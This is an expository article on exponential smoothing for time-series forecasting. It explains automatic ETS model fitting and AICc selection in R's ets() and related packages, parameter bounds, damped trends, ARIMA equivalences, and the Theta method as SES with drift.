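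Taylor's double seasonal smoothing, published in 2003, adds a second set of seasonal factors to the multiplicative Holt-Winters method, so that one set covers the time of day and the other the time of the week. He tried it on half-hourly electricity demand and found that each error still helped to predict the next, so he added a share of the last error to the next forecast. According to Gardner, the result was more accurate than both the ordinary Holt-Winters method and a version of ARIMA with two seasons. TBATS, which De Livera and colleagues introduced in 2011, describes each cycle with a small number of sine and cosine waves instead of one number per season. It can handle several cycles at once, including cycles whose length is not a whole number of periods, such as a year of 365.25 days.

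The second restriction is that standard ETS uses nothing except the past of the series. A sales promotion therefore lifts the level just as the clerk's typing error did, and the forecast for the next, ordinary week is too high. The remedy is to add the outside information to the measurement equation:

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + c\,z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $z_t$ could be 1 in promotion weeks and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the usual effect of a promotion. The software estimates $c$ along with the smoothing parameters, and only the part of sales that the promotion does not explain affects the level. Hyndman and colleagues' 2008 book has a chapter on such models, and Svetunkov's es() function accepts outside variables and can select among them. His more general function, adam(), combines ETS with ARIMA and regression. It also allows several seasonal cycles and error distributions other than the normal,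 and has a separate component for series with many zeros.

We cannot estimate $c$ for an event with no precedent in the data, such as a planned price rise. Gardner reports that Williams and Miller recommend putting the expected effect into the forecast equation by hand and letting the usual updates run. If the event goes roughly as planned, this is more accurate than correcting the finished forecast, because the smoothing equations compare each observation with a forecast that already includes the change.

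A model with outside variables also needs their future values to make a forecast. A shop knows its own promotion calendar, but an electricity company that adds temperature to its model has to forecast the temperature too, and any error in that forecast carries over into the demand forecast.

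## How an ETS model is fitted and selected automatically

To forecast a series with ETS, someone has to choose a model, its smoothing parameters and the states it starts from. A firm with thousands of products cannot do this by hand. Hyndman and colleagues published a procedure in 2002 that makes all these choices from the data, and Hyndman and Khandakar described its implementation in the R language in 2008. For each series, the software does the following:

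1. It lists the ETS models that suit the data.
2. For each model, it finds the parameters and starting states that make the data most probable.
3. It gives each fitted model a score that rewards fit and penalises parameters, and keeps the model with the best score.
4. It runs that model forward from its latest states to get the forecasts and prediction intervals.

Most people know this procedure through the ets() function in the R package forecast, which *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) calls the de facto standard tool for forecasting in many areas. The function's source code, *R/ets.R*, contains many details that the papers leave out.

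### Candidate models

By default, ets() excludes models with multiplicative trends and considers the remaining 15, according to *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026). It considers only the six additive models if the series contains zeros or negative values, and only the six non-seasonal models if the data are yearly or cover no more than one seasonal cycle.

If the seasonal cycle is longer than 24 periods, ets() prints a warning and ignores the season, so hourly data with a weekly cycle of 168 hours get a non-seasonal model. With six observations or fewer, the function instead uses a simpler routine that compares Holt's method with simple exponential smoothing.

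### The likelihood

Once the starting states and smoothing parameters have trial values, the software can run through the history and compute every one-step error. Under the model, each observation comes from a normal distribution centred on its forecast, with standard deviation $\sigma$ times $r_t$, the error scale from the general form (1 for additive errors, the forecast for multiplicative ones). Multiplying these probabilities over all $n$ observations gives the likelihood $L$, and taking logarithms gives

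$$-2\log L = n\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + 2\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log|r_t| + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t^2$$

Whatever the errors are, the best value of $\sigma^2$ is their average square. Substituting it and dropping the constants leaves the criterion that the software minimises:

$$L^* = n\log\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t^2\right) + 2\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log|r_t|$$

Once the starting states of an ETS model are set, the ordinary smoothing equations give the exact value of every innovation, so computing the likelihood does not require a Kalman filter. The filter, an algorithm that updates both the estimate of each state and the uncertainty around it, is needed for two-error models such as Muth's.

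With additive errors the second sum is zero, so minimising $L^*$ is equivalent to minimising the sum of squared errors. The table shows this calculation for simple exponential smoothing on the observations 110, 104 and 98.

| Starting level | Alpha | Errors | Sum of squares | $L^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 10, 1, −5.3 | 129.1 | 14.58 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10, 3, −3.3 | 119.9 | 14.36 |
| 106 | 0.3 | 4, −3.2, −8.24 | 94.1 | 13.63 |

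Lowering alpha reduces the error a little, but raising the starting level reduces it much more, because a poor starting level causes a large part of the error on a series this short.

With multiplicative errors, the second sum stops the fit from favouring high forecasts. Suppose sales alternate between 50 and 150, and the model must always forecast the same number. The forecast with the smallest squared relative errors is 125, because dividing by a larger forecast shrinks the relative errors. With the second sum included, the best forecast is 100.

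The same term makes the scores of additive and multiplicative models comparable. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 50 and 200 over 24 periods, and every error is 5% of the forecast. $L^*$ is then 171.6 for additive errors and 153.5 for multiplicative errors, so the multiplicative model is correctly preferred because its value is lower. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that accuracy measures such as the mean squared error cannot be used to choose between the two models, because both can give identical point forecasts.

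### Starting states and the search

The search for the lowest $L^*$ needs starting values. For a seasonal model with at least three full cycles of data, ets() estimates the season by classical decomposition, which averages each month's deviations from a moving average. With fewer cycles, it fits a straight line plus a single smooth wave per year. It then removes the season from the data. The starting level is the average of the first ten adjusted observations, or of the first two cycles if that is longer. If the model has a trend, ets() instead fits a straight line to the same observations to get both the starting level and the slope.

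The software then uses the Nelder-Mead method to adjust the starting states and the parameters together. This method computes $L^*$ at a set of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst one. The starting values of the additive seasonal effects sum to zero, so only eleven of the twelve in a monthly model are free. A monthly model with a damped trend has 13 free starting states and four parameters, and Gardner describes fitting it as a search in 17 dimensions.

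He also warns that such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, and advises starting it from several places. ets() starts it once per model. Svetunkov's es() restarts the search from different values if the first attempt fails, according to R-bloggers' *«smooth» package for R. es() function. Part VI. Parameters optimisation*.

Hyndman and Khandakar write that estimating the starting states along with the parameters often gives substantially better forecasts than a rule of thumb, but this is disputed. Gardner cites a 1991 study in which Makridakis and Hibon refitted three non-seasonal smoothing methods to the 1,001 series of the M1 competition, using several kinds of starting values and several definitions of error. These choices hardly changed the average accuracy on later data, and the results were similar on a set of telecommunications series. However, they removed seasonality before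 fitting, so their result is little evidence about the eleven seasonal effects of a monthly model, each of which has only one observation per year to correct it.

### Parameter bounds

The traditional limits on the smoothing parameters keep every update a weighted average. They define the usual region:

$$0 < \alpha < 1, \qquad 0 < \beta < \alpha, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1-\alpha, \qquad 0 < \phi < 1$$

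*7.6 Estimation and model selection*, a copy of a textbook chapter, explains that R narrows the range of the damping factor to between 0.8 and 0.98 to avoid numerical difficulties. Forecasts rise by at most 4 times the current trend before levelling off when the factor is 0.8, and by at most 49 times when it is 0.98.

Another way to limit the parameters is to require that the influence of the distant past fades to zero. In simple exponential smoothing, the starting level has weight $(1-\alpha)^t$ after $t$ observations. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the weight is multiplied by −0.5 each period and shrinks to 0.1% in size after ten. If $\alpha$ is 2.1, it is multiplied by −1.1 each period and grows in size without limit. The admissible region for this model is therefore $0 < \alpha < 2$, twice as wide as the usual range of 0 to 1.

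Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2007), in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*, derived the admissible region for the six additive models. They wrote each update as a matrix times the old states plus a multiple of the new observation, and required every eigenvalue of the matrix to have magnitude less than 1, so that the effect of old states fades to zero with repeated multiplication. For ETS(A,A,N) this gives $0 < \alpha < 2$ and $0 < \beta < 4 - 2\alpha$. For all three non-seasonal models, the usual region lies inside the admissible one.

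For seasonal models with a trend, the usual limits and the conditions in the 2007 paper each allow parameter values that the other excludes. For example, a monthly ETS(A,A,A) model with an alpha of 0.5, a beta of 0.3 and a gamma of 0.1 satisfies the usual limits, but the 2007 conditions require beta to be below about 0.18 for that alpha and gamma. At 0.3, the trend reacts so strongly to each error that it follows the annual cycle, and a mistake in the starting seasonal pattern slowly grows instead of fading. Gardner reports that the usual limits are safe for quarterly models but not for monthly ones.

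By default, ets() requires parameters to satisfy both sets of limits. If a combination violates either one, ets() makes $L^*$ infinite, and the search moves elsewhere.

### The score that picks the model

The likelihood cannot choose between models by itself, because extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the history. One alternative is to hold back the end of the series and compare forecasts of it. Hyndman and Khandakar consider this unreliable for a single series, which usually yields too few errors, and recommend a penalty on the number of parameters instead. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points for each parameter:

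$$\text{AIC} = L^* + 2k$$

The corrected version, AICc, adds a further penalty that is large when the series is short:

$$\text{AICc} = L^* + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Automatic selection chooses the model with the lowest score on an information criterion. According to the change log on CRAN, the archive of R packages, ets() has used AICc by default since version 5.0. For a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ observations, the two penalty terms in AICc add up to $2kn/(n-k-1)$, which grows without limit as $k$ approaches $n-1$.

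The count $k$ includes the smoothing parameters, the damping factor if there is one, the free starting states and the variance $\sigma^2$. For monthly data, ETS(A,N,A) has alpha, gamma, a starting level, eleven seasonal effects and the variance, which makes 15. ETS(A,N,N) has alpha, a starting level and the variance, which makes 3.

The packages count the variance as a parameter. *R/ets.R* counts the parameters it has fitted and adds one for the variance. In OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS*, the AICc of a quarterly ETS(M,N,M) model exceeds the AIC by 1.5556. With 80 observations, this difference corresponds to 7 parameters: alpha, gamma, the level, three free seasonal effects and the variance. The es() function reports 5 parameters for ETS(A,A,N), including the variance.

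Hyndman and Khandakar's formula leaves the variance out of the parameter count. This doesn't affect which model AIC selects, because counting the variance would add 2 to every model's score, but it makes the AICc penalty too small on short series.

### Why two years of data give a flat forecast

With 24 monthly observations, the AICc penalty for ETS(A,N,A) is 2 × 15 × 24 / 8 = 90. For ETS(A,N,N) it is 2 × 3 × 24 / 20 = 7.2. The seasonal model has to make up the difference of 82.8 through a lower $L^*$, which for additive errors is 24 times the logarithm of the sum of squared errors. It wins only if

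$$\frac{\text{squared error with season}}{\text{squared error without}} < e^{-82.8/24} = 0.032$$

The seasonal component must therefore remove about 97% of the squared error. With 48 observations the penalties are 45 and 6.5, and the required reduction falls to 55%. The table shows the required reduction for different series lengths and criteria. BIC, which ets() also offers, has a penalty of $\log n$ per parameter instead of AIC's 2.

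| Months of data | AICc | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 97% | 63% | 80% |
| 36 | 73% | 49% | 70% |
| 48 | 55% | 39% | 62% |
| 60 | 44% | 33% | 56% |
| 120 | 21% | 18% | 38% |

The same thing happens with quarterly data at eight observations. ETS(A,N,A) has 7 parameters, so the denominator $n-k-1$ in the AICc correction is zero, and no seasonal pattern is strong enough for the model to be selected.

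*test ets* (2026), a software test for the R package fable, fits ETS to the first 24 months of a series of male deaths from lung disease in the UK, which peak every winter. The expected result has only two estimated parameters, an alpha of 1 and a starting level of 2,134, so the forecast is a flat line at the last observation.

Some strictness is necessary, because twelve monthly averages fitted to 24 observations of pure noise remove 48% of the squared error on average. The 63% reduction that AIC requires is therefore not far above what chance can produce. But the 97% that AICc requires is much stricter than good point forecasts need. Suppose sales have a constant average, a fixed monthly pattern, and noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the monthly pattern has a standard deviation above about 7, forecasting each month by the average of its two past values beats forecasting every month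 by the overall average. The pattern's standard deviation typically has to reach about 38 before AICc chooses a seasonal model.

The gap arises because AICc scores the whole forecast distribution. A model with 15 parameters and 24 observations fits the noise so closely that its average squared error is only about half the true variance, which makes its distribution far too narrow. Most of the penalty is for this narrowness. However, ets() partly corrects it after selection by dividing the sum of squared errors by the number of observations minus the number of parameters when it estimates $\sigma^2$. The point forecast therefore loses its seasonal pattern because of a flaw that mainly affects the intervals. This may partly explain why AutoETS did badly on two-cycle series in the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues.

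A forecaster who knows that the data are seasonal can avoid this by telling the software to consider only seasonal models.

### One damped trend for everything

A much simpler alternative to selection is to fit a damped trend to every series, after removing any seasonality. In a 2005 review of the research, Gardner called the results on selection inconclusive and found the damped trend still hard to beat. Hyndman and colleagues had compared their procedure with commercial software and rule-based systems but not with this alternative, so Gardner made the comparison from published results. The figures are average percentage errors over all horizons, with symmetric percentage errors used for M3.

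| Series | Damped trend for all | Model selected by AIC |
|---|---|---|
| M1, 1,001 series | 16.2 | 17.6 |
| M3 yearly, 645 series | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| M3 quarterly, 756 series | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| M3 monthly, 1,428 series | 14.6 | 14.5 |

On the M3 monthly data, automatic selection did better at short horizons, with an error of 12.3% three months ahead, against 13.0% for the damped trend. It did worst at long horizons, with an error of 29.0% against 21.7% on the M1 series 18 periods ahead. Hyndman and Khandakar also report that the procedure forecasts well up to about six periods ahead, and that it beat every other method in the two competitions on short-term seasonal forecasts.

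Gardner's comparison is a fair test of the 2002 procedure, but not quite of the current one. The 2002 procedure used the AIC, which penalises parameters too lightly on short series such as M3's yearly data, and it started damping one period late. Switching to AICc should have helped most on the yearly data, where automatic selection did worse in the comparison, though the table cannot show by how much.

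Gardner and McKenzie (2009) explain in *Why the damped trend works* that fitting the parameters of the damped trend method already amounts to selecting a model, because the method contains simpler ones, such as simple exponential smoothing, as special cases. They fitted it to all 3,003 series in M3 and recorded which case each fit produced.

Only 43% of the fits were true damped trends. Another 25% had a beta of 0 and a phi below 1, which describes an early trend that dies out and never returns. Holt's undamped trend accounted for 10%, and simple smoothing for less than 1%. These shares don't measure how many series really have trends, because the fitting had no penalty for parameters and so included a trend whenever it reduced the error at all.

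The special case identified also depends on the starting values. When Gardner and McKenzie estimated the starting trend from the whole history instead of the first five observations, the share of true damped trends fell from 43% to 28%, but the average error rose only from 13.5% to 13.8%. Most fits produced forecasts that level off under either choice of starting values, and this mattered much more than identifying the right special case.

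### Combining models instead of choosing one

Selection has a weakness that neither side of this dispute addressed. If a model with a flat forecast scores 200.0 and one with a trend scores 200.1, the software uses the flat forecast alone, although the data barely distinguish the two. One more observation can reverse the order and change the forecast abruptly. Weighting the models avoids the jump. Akaike weights depend on how far each model's score lies above the best one:

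$$w_i = \frac{e^{-\Delta_i/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/2}}, \qquad \Delta_i = \text{AICc}_i - \min_j \text{AICc}_j$$

Three models with scores of 200, 201 and 204 get weights of 57%, 35% and 8%.

*Combining exponential smoothing forecasts using Akaike weights* (Kolassa, 2011) tested weighted combinations of forecasts on the M1 and M3 series, with weights from AIC, AICc and BIC. The weighted combinations were more accurate than the single selected model's forecasts, and their prediction intervals had better coverage. Simple combinations, such as the median of the forecasts, did about as well as weighted ones overall, but were sometimes worse than the single selected model. The scores are therefore useful for judging which models to trust, but selecting only one model discards some of that information. These results don't show that weighting beats a damped trend for every series.

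Others have tried to replace the scores. In *fETSmcs*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on simulated series to predict which error, trend and seasonal components a series needs. Their main aim was to save time on large collections, since the software no longer has to fit every candidate. They evaluated the method on the M4 data and reported better forecasts on a monthly hospital data set.

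### Software and its defaults

The package fable, by some of the same developers, reimplements and extends forecast. According to fable's documentation, its function ETS() considers the same components as ets(), selects by AICc and uses the same parameter ranges. Before version 9.0.0 of forecast, ets() by default reduced a series with missing values to its longest unbroken stretch, so a single gap in the middle could remove half the history. Since 9.0.0 it accepts missing values.

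Python has several implementations. Nixtla's StatsForecast includes AutoETS, which follows the R design. Nixtla's *AutoETS Model* takes most of its explanation from the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos. A wrapper for AutoETS, yohou-nixtla's *AutoETSForecaster*, selects the model automatically but assumes a cycle of length 1 unless the user sets another, so by default monthly data get a non-seasonal model however long the history is. Even with matching settings, the R and StatsForecast versions do not produce the same errors.

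In the statsmodels library, the user chooses the model. The library implements every combination of components, and statsmodels' *ETS models* warns that not all of them are stable. The library's documentation lists one starting value for each season, so monthly data has twelve. Counting all twelve as parameters, instead of eleven, raises the AICc penalty for ETS(A,N,A) on 24 observations from 90 to 110.

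R users also have Svetunkov's smooth package, with its wider choice of models. The table lists the main differences among the other packages.

| Software | Chooses the model by default? | Default to check |
|---|---|---|
| forecast, ets() | Yes, among up to 15, by AICc | Ignores cycles longer than 24 |
| fable, ETS() | Yes, among up to 15, by AICc | Short series tend to lose their season |
| StatsForecast, AutoETS | Yes | Season length |
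| statsmodels | No | The user picks the components |
| sktime, AutoETS (older version) | No | Selection is off, criterion is AIC |

The last row matters when reading benchmarks, because two papers can both report results for "AutoETS" that come from quite different procedures. In the older version of sktime, another Python library, AutoETS fits one fixed model unless the user switches automatic selection on. With selection on, it uses the AIC, so on two years of monthly data a seasonal component has to remove 63% of the squared error to be selected, instead of 97% under the AICc.

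## Why a few smoothing parameters forecast many kinds of series well

The damped trend method has three smoothing parameters, and fitting it to every series is about as accurate as choosing a model for each one. SES has only one parameter, yet Gardner considered it the most robust forecasting method because it had done well on many series that its underlying model does not describe. There are several explanations for these results. Some are theorems, but it is unclear how many real series meet their conditions.

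### A moving level seen through noise

The oldest explanation is that SES is the best possible forecast for one common kind of series. Milton Friedman estimated a household's permanent income, the part it can expect to last, by an exponentially weighted average of its past incomes. According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, he justified this only informally. In 1960 John Muth found a process for which this formula is optimal, the two-error model from the section on the ETS equations. In this model, a random shock moves the level each period, and each observation is the level plus temporary noise. If the shocks and the noise are normally distributed, no forecast from the past of such a series has a lower mean squared error than SES with the right alpha. The same number is the best forecast for every future period, because the level is as likely to fall as to rise.

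The right alpha depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio $q$, which is the variance of the level shocks divided by the variance of the noise. Let the noise have variance 1, and let $P$ be the variance of the forecaster's error about the level just before an observation arrives. The best weight for the new observation is $P/(P+1)$, which is alpha, and using it cuts the error variance from $P$ to $\alpha$. The next shock then adds $q$. After a long history the two effects balance, so $P = \alpha + q$, and substituting this into $\alpha = P/(P+1)$ gives

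$$\alpha^2 = q(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

A variance ratio of 0.05 gives an alpha of 0.2, and a ratio of 0.5 gives an alpha of 0.5. QuantEcon computes an example numerically in which level shocks have a standard deviation of 1 and noise has a standard deviation of 5, so the ratio is 0.04. Both the computation and the formula give an alpha of 0.181.

The forecaster doesn't need to know alpha precisely. Using $\alpha$ when the right value is $\alpha_0$ raises the one-step squared error by the fraction $(\alpha - \alpha_0)^2 / [\alpha(2-\alpha)]$. When the right value is 0.2, the error rises by 2% if the forecaster uses 0.3, 5% for 0.1, and 6% for 0.4. A short history may give a poor estimate of alpha, but this makes the forecasts only slightly worse.

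Muth's proof assumes an infinitely long history. Gardner reports that in 1995 Satchell and Timmermann derived the best weights for a finite history and found that exponential weights still did well, unless the level shocks were exceptionally small compared with the noise.

Gardner cites work by Rossana and Seater, also from 1995, showing that economic series published at long intervals often look like this process. He warns against reading too much into the resemblance, because the published figures were sums or averages of more frequent data, and this aggregation had destroyed the information about how those data arose.

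A pattern created by averaging is as useful to a forecaster as one in the underlying process, but averaging doesn't always produce a series that forecasting software handles well. For example, if a price follows a random walk from day to day, the best forecast of its quarterly averages is SES with an alpha of about 1.27. Alpha is above 1 because a price that rose late in one quarter starts the next quarter above the previous quarter's average. Software that keeps alpha below 1 ends up close to the naive forecast, whose squared error is about 7% higher than that of the best forecast.

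### The ARIMA models inside ETS

Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, showed that Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis already contains Muth's result as a special case. Lang's proof uses the changes in the series from one period to the next. Each change is a level shock plus the new noise minus the old noise, so it shares a noise term only with the changes immediately before and after it. That pattern identifies the series as an ARIMA process.

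ARIMA models have three orders. In ARIMA($p$, $d$, $q$), $p$ is the number of past values in the equation, $d$ is the number of times the forecaster replaces the series by its period-to-period changes, and $q$ is the number of past errors (not the signal-to-noise ratio). For SES, subtracting one observation from the next and using the smoothing equation for the level gives

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \varepsilon_t - (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

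This is ARIMA(0,1,1), which uses no past values, one round of differencing and one past error. The same steps applied to the damped trend give ARIMA(1,1,2), which reduces to simpler models at particular parameter values. The table uses the $\beta$ of the ETS equations.

| Damping factor | Smoothing parameters | Equivalent model |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Any | ARIMA(1,1,2) |
| Between 0 and 1 | $\alpha = 1$ | ARIMA(1,1,1) |
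| Between 0 and 1 | $\alpha = \beta = 1$ | ARIMA(1,1,0) |
| 1 | Any | ARIMA(0,2,2) |
| 0 | Any | ARIMA(0,1,1) |
| 0 | $\alpha = 1$ | ARIMA(0,1,0), the random walk |

*Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) fitted the damped trend to the 1,001 series of the M1 competition and found all six models among the results. Fitting the damped trend therefore covers several of the models that an ARIMA specialist would choose between, but only part of each model's parameter range. In a general ARIMA(1,1,2) model, for example, the coefficient that corresponds to the damping factor can be negative, which the damped trend does not allow.

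The additive seasonal models also have ARIMA equivalents, but these are complicated. For monthly data, the equivalent of ETS(A,A,A) includes 13 past errors, and three smoothing parameters determine their coefficients. Gardner doubted that anyone would ever arrive at such a model by the usual ARIMA procedure of inspecting autocorrelations.

ETS models with multiplicative errors or multiplicative seasons have no ARIMA equivalent, because an ARIMA model is linear and its errors have the same variance at every level of the series. This ended the argument, accepted by many statisticians in the mid-1980s, that exponential smoothing could be ignored as a special case of ARIMA. Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, had shown that Brown's smoothing methods give the lowest mean squared error only for a limited subclass of ARIMA processes,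 so anyone who uses them tacitly assumes a process of that kind.

Their theorem is correct, but a wider class of models helps only if the forecaster picks the right member of it. Gardner describes a simulation in which Hyndman (2001) generated series from ARIMA(0,1,1), the process for which SES is optimal, and let the Akaike criterion choose among three kinds of ARIMA model, each with and without a constant. The true model was among the candidates, but the criterion often picked the wrong one, so the chosen models had significantly larger squared errors than SES. The test favoured SES, since its model was the true one for every series, but it does measure the accuracy lost by having to choose a model.

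The range of models that the damped trend method covers is a weaker explanation for its accuracy than it first appears. If the method did well because its parameters find the right special case, it should do best on series that call for damping. But Gardner reports a 1996 study by Tashman and Kruk in which it did better on series with strong trends than on series for which the selection rules recommended it. Three selection procedures in that study also seldom agreed on which method a series needed.

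### What a wrong model costs

Few series follow the SES model exactly, so its success depends on how much accuracy it loses on the others. For some processes the loss can be computed exactly. A first-order autoregression, AR(1), fluctuates around a fixed mean, zero in this case:

$$y_t = \rho\,y_{t-1} + u_t$$

With $\rho$ at 0.5, each value keeps half of the previous value's distance from the mean and adds a new shock $u_t$. SES is the wrong model for this series because it forecasts the current level for every future period, while the series tends to return to its mean.

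The true model forecasts half of the last observation, and its squared error is $1 - \rho^2$, or 0.75, of the variance of the series. For SES, the one-step squared error as a share of the variance is

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{(2-\alpha)(1-\rho+\alpha\rho)}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the best alpha is 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.889. This is 18.5% higher than the true model's, or about 9% higher in root mean squared error.

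Among AR(1) series with a positive coefficient $\rho$, SES does worst at one step, relative to the optimal forecast, when $\rho = 0.5$. When $\rho$ is above one third and alpha is at its best value, the ratio of the SES mean squared error to that of the optimal forecast is $8\rho/(1+\rho)^3$. At $\rho = 0.9$ the excess is only 5%, because a series that returns to its mean so slowly is hard to distinguish from a random walk. Pandit and Wu made a related argument in *Exponential Smoothing as a Special Case of a Linear Stochastic System* (1974). They showed that SES is a limiting case of a broad family of processes and offered this as the reason it predicts many business and quality-control series well.

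SES loses this protection when the coefficient is negative. If $\rho$ is −0.9, high values follow low ones almost every period, as they might for a wholesaler who buys heavily one month and hardly at all the next. SES then does best by forecasting the mean, and its squared error is over five times that of the true model.

The loss also grows with the horizon if the forecaster keeps using the alpha that is best for one-step-ahead forecasts. The next table shows this for the series with $\rho = 0.5$. Errors are shares of the series' variance, and percentages show how far each error exceeds the true model's.

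| Periods ahead | True model | SES, alpha 0.5 | SES, best alpha for that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.889 (18.5%) | 0.889 (18.5%) |
| 2 | 0.938 | 1.222 (30%) | 1.000 (7%) |
| 3 | 0.984 | 1.389 (41%) | 1.000 (2%) |
| 12 | 1.000 | 1.555 (56%) | 1.000 (0%) |

For forecasts two or more periods ahead, the best alpha is 0, which makes the forecast the average of the whole history. With an alpha of 0.5, SES carries today's deviation from the mean into every future period, and a year ahead this deviation only adds error.

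Tiao and Xu (1993), in *Robustness of Maximum-Likelihood-Estimates for Multistep Predictions*, developed an argument David Cox began in 1961, that simple exponential smoothing (SES) is more robust at long horizons if the forecaster adjusts the smoothing parameter alpha to each horizon. Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, summarises their general bounds on the loss. The bounds apply to series that return to a mean and have one past value and one past error in their equation, with positive coefficients and the larger one on the past value. For these series, the one-step squared error of SES is less than 20% above the true model's. If the forecaster adjusts alpha to each horizon, the excess never passes one third. Keeping the one-step alpha can double the squared error at long horizons, compared with adjusting it.

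Tiao and Xu also tried this on a series from Box and Jenkins's textbook on ARIMA models. They made forecasts from 57 successive origins, with histories of 101 to 157 observations. Up to seven periods ahead, the ordinary alpha did about as well as the adjusted version or better. At longer horizons its squared error was about 1.3 to 1.6 times as large, and from 15 periods ahead the adjusted forecast was the average of the history. This is one series with overlapping forecasts, but the results were much as expected from the AR(1) calculation.

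When SES is the right model, adjusting alpha to the forecast horizon makes its estimate less precise. According to Chevillon, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of $1 + (h-1)(1-\theta^2)$, where $\theta$ is $1-\alpha$ and $h$ is the horizon. For an alpha of 0.2 and a horizon of 12, the variance is about five times as large. The usual fitting procedure for ETS minimises one-step errors, which avoids this increase but risks larger losses of accuracy on series that return to a mean.

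### Why damping helps

Damping limits the harm from a badly estimated trend. If the estimated monthly trend is too high by 1 unit, an undamped forecast two years ahead is too high by 24. With a damping factor of 0.9, the same mistake adds at most 9 units, however long the horizon. Researchers already knew in the 1960s that correcting SES for a trend could raise the total error. *A Note on Exponential Smoothing and Autocorrelated Inputs* (Cohen, 1963) pointed out that the correction interacts with the random part of the series.

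Gardner and McKenzie (1985) isolated the effect of damping by forecasting the M1 series with and without it, using the same seasonal adjustment and the same kind of starting values. The figures are absolute percentage errors.

| Periods ahead | Mean, damped | Mean, linear | Median, damped | Median, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
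| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |
| All horizons | 16.2 | 18.1 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Only the monthly series had forecasts beyond eight periods, so the errors at 12 periods can be lower than those at 6. Damping lowers the overall mean error by 1.9 points but the median by only 0.4. It makes little difference on a typical series, and most of the gain comes from a minority of series on which a straight-line forecast has large errors.

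Damping every trend regardless of the data can also cause large errors. FORSYS, a commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski, damped the trend in every series, and damped noisier series more heavily. In the M1 competition it generally had the best median error, but its mean error was poor because its forecasts were far too low for series that kept growing. The damped trend method avoids this by estimating the damping factor from each series.

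In a sample of 111 series, Gardner and McKenzie found that the fitted damping factor left the trend undamped in about 80% of the yearly series. It damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were more erratic. The sample contained only 20 yearly series, though, and when Gardner and McKenzie repeated the exercise in 2009 on the 645 yearly series of M3, about 71% of the fits included some damping.

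The equations of ETS(A,Ad,N) have a feature that is hard to believe as a description of the world: the trend fades by the same percentage every period. Gardner and McKenzie proposed a different model that leads to the same forecasts. Each period a random switch $A_t$ is 1 with probability $\phi$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\begin{aligned} y_t &= \ell_{t-1} + A_t b_{t-1} + v_t \\ \ell_t &= \ell_{t-1} + A_t b_{t-1} + h_1 v_t \\ b_t &= A_t b_{t-1} + h_2 v_t \end{aligned}$$

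The $v_t$ are random errors, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ correspond to alpha and beta, although their values usually differ from those in the ETS model. While the switch is 1, the trend continues at full strength. When it is 0, the old trend stops and a new one starts from the latest error. The chance that today's trend is still running $h$ periods from now is $\phi^h$. On average, the trend therefore adds $\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h$ times its current value over $h$ periods, which is the same sum as in the damped forecast.

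This means the damping factor can be read as the probability that a trend survives another period. With a factor of 0.9, a trend lasts nine more periods on average, so the forecast levels off at today's level plus nine times the current trend. If sales are growing by 2 units a month, the chance that this growth lasts another year is 28%. The forecast for twelve months ahead is about 13 units above today's level, between the 24-unit rise if the trend lasts and the much smaller rise if it stops early.

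Gardner and McKenzie prefer this model to the ETS version because it allows trends to change suddenly as well as gradually. The two models imply different ranges of outcomes but give the same point forecasts. The evidence from M1 and M3 concerns only point forecasts, so it cannot show which model is closer to the truth. It does support the practical assumption both models share, that most trends are less permanent than they look.

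### The Theta method is SES with half a trend

The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos introduced in 2000, became well known for its results in the M3 competition. After removing any seasonal pattern, the forecaster fits a straight regression line $A + Bt$ to the whole history and builds two series. The first is the line itself. The second doubles every deviation from the line, so it equals $2y_t - (A + Bt)$. The average of the two is the seasonally adjusted series $y_t$. The forecaster then extends the line, forecasts the second series with simple exponential smoothing (SES), and averages the two forecasts.

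Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that the result is SES with a drift, a fixed amount added every period. The main steps are short. SES is a weighted average, so smoothing $2y_t - (A+Bt)$ gives twice the smoothed series minus the smoothed line. A smoothed line lags behind the line itself, and after a long history the lag is $B(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. If $\ell_n$ is the ordinary SES level at the last observation, $n$, the average of the two forecasts for $h$ periods ahead is

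$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[A + B(n+h)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[2\ell_n - (A+Bn) + \tfrac{B(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right] = \ell_n + \frac{B}{2}\left[h + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right]$$

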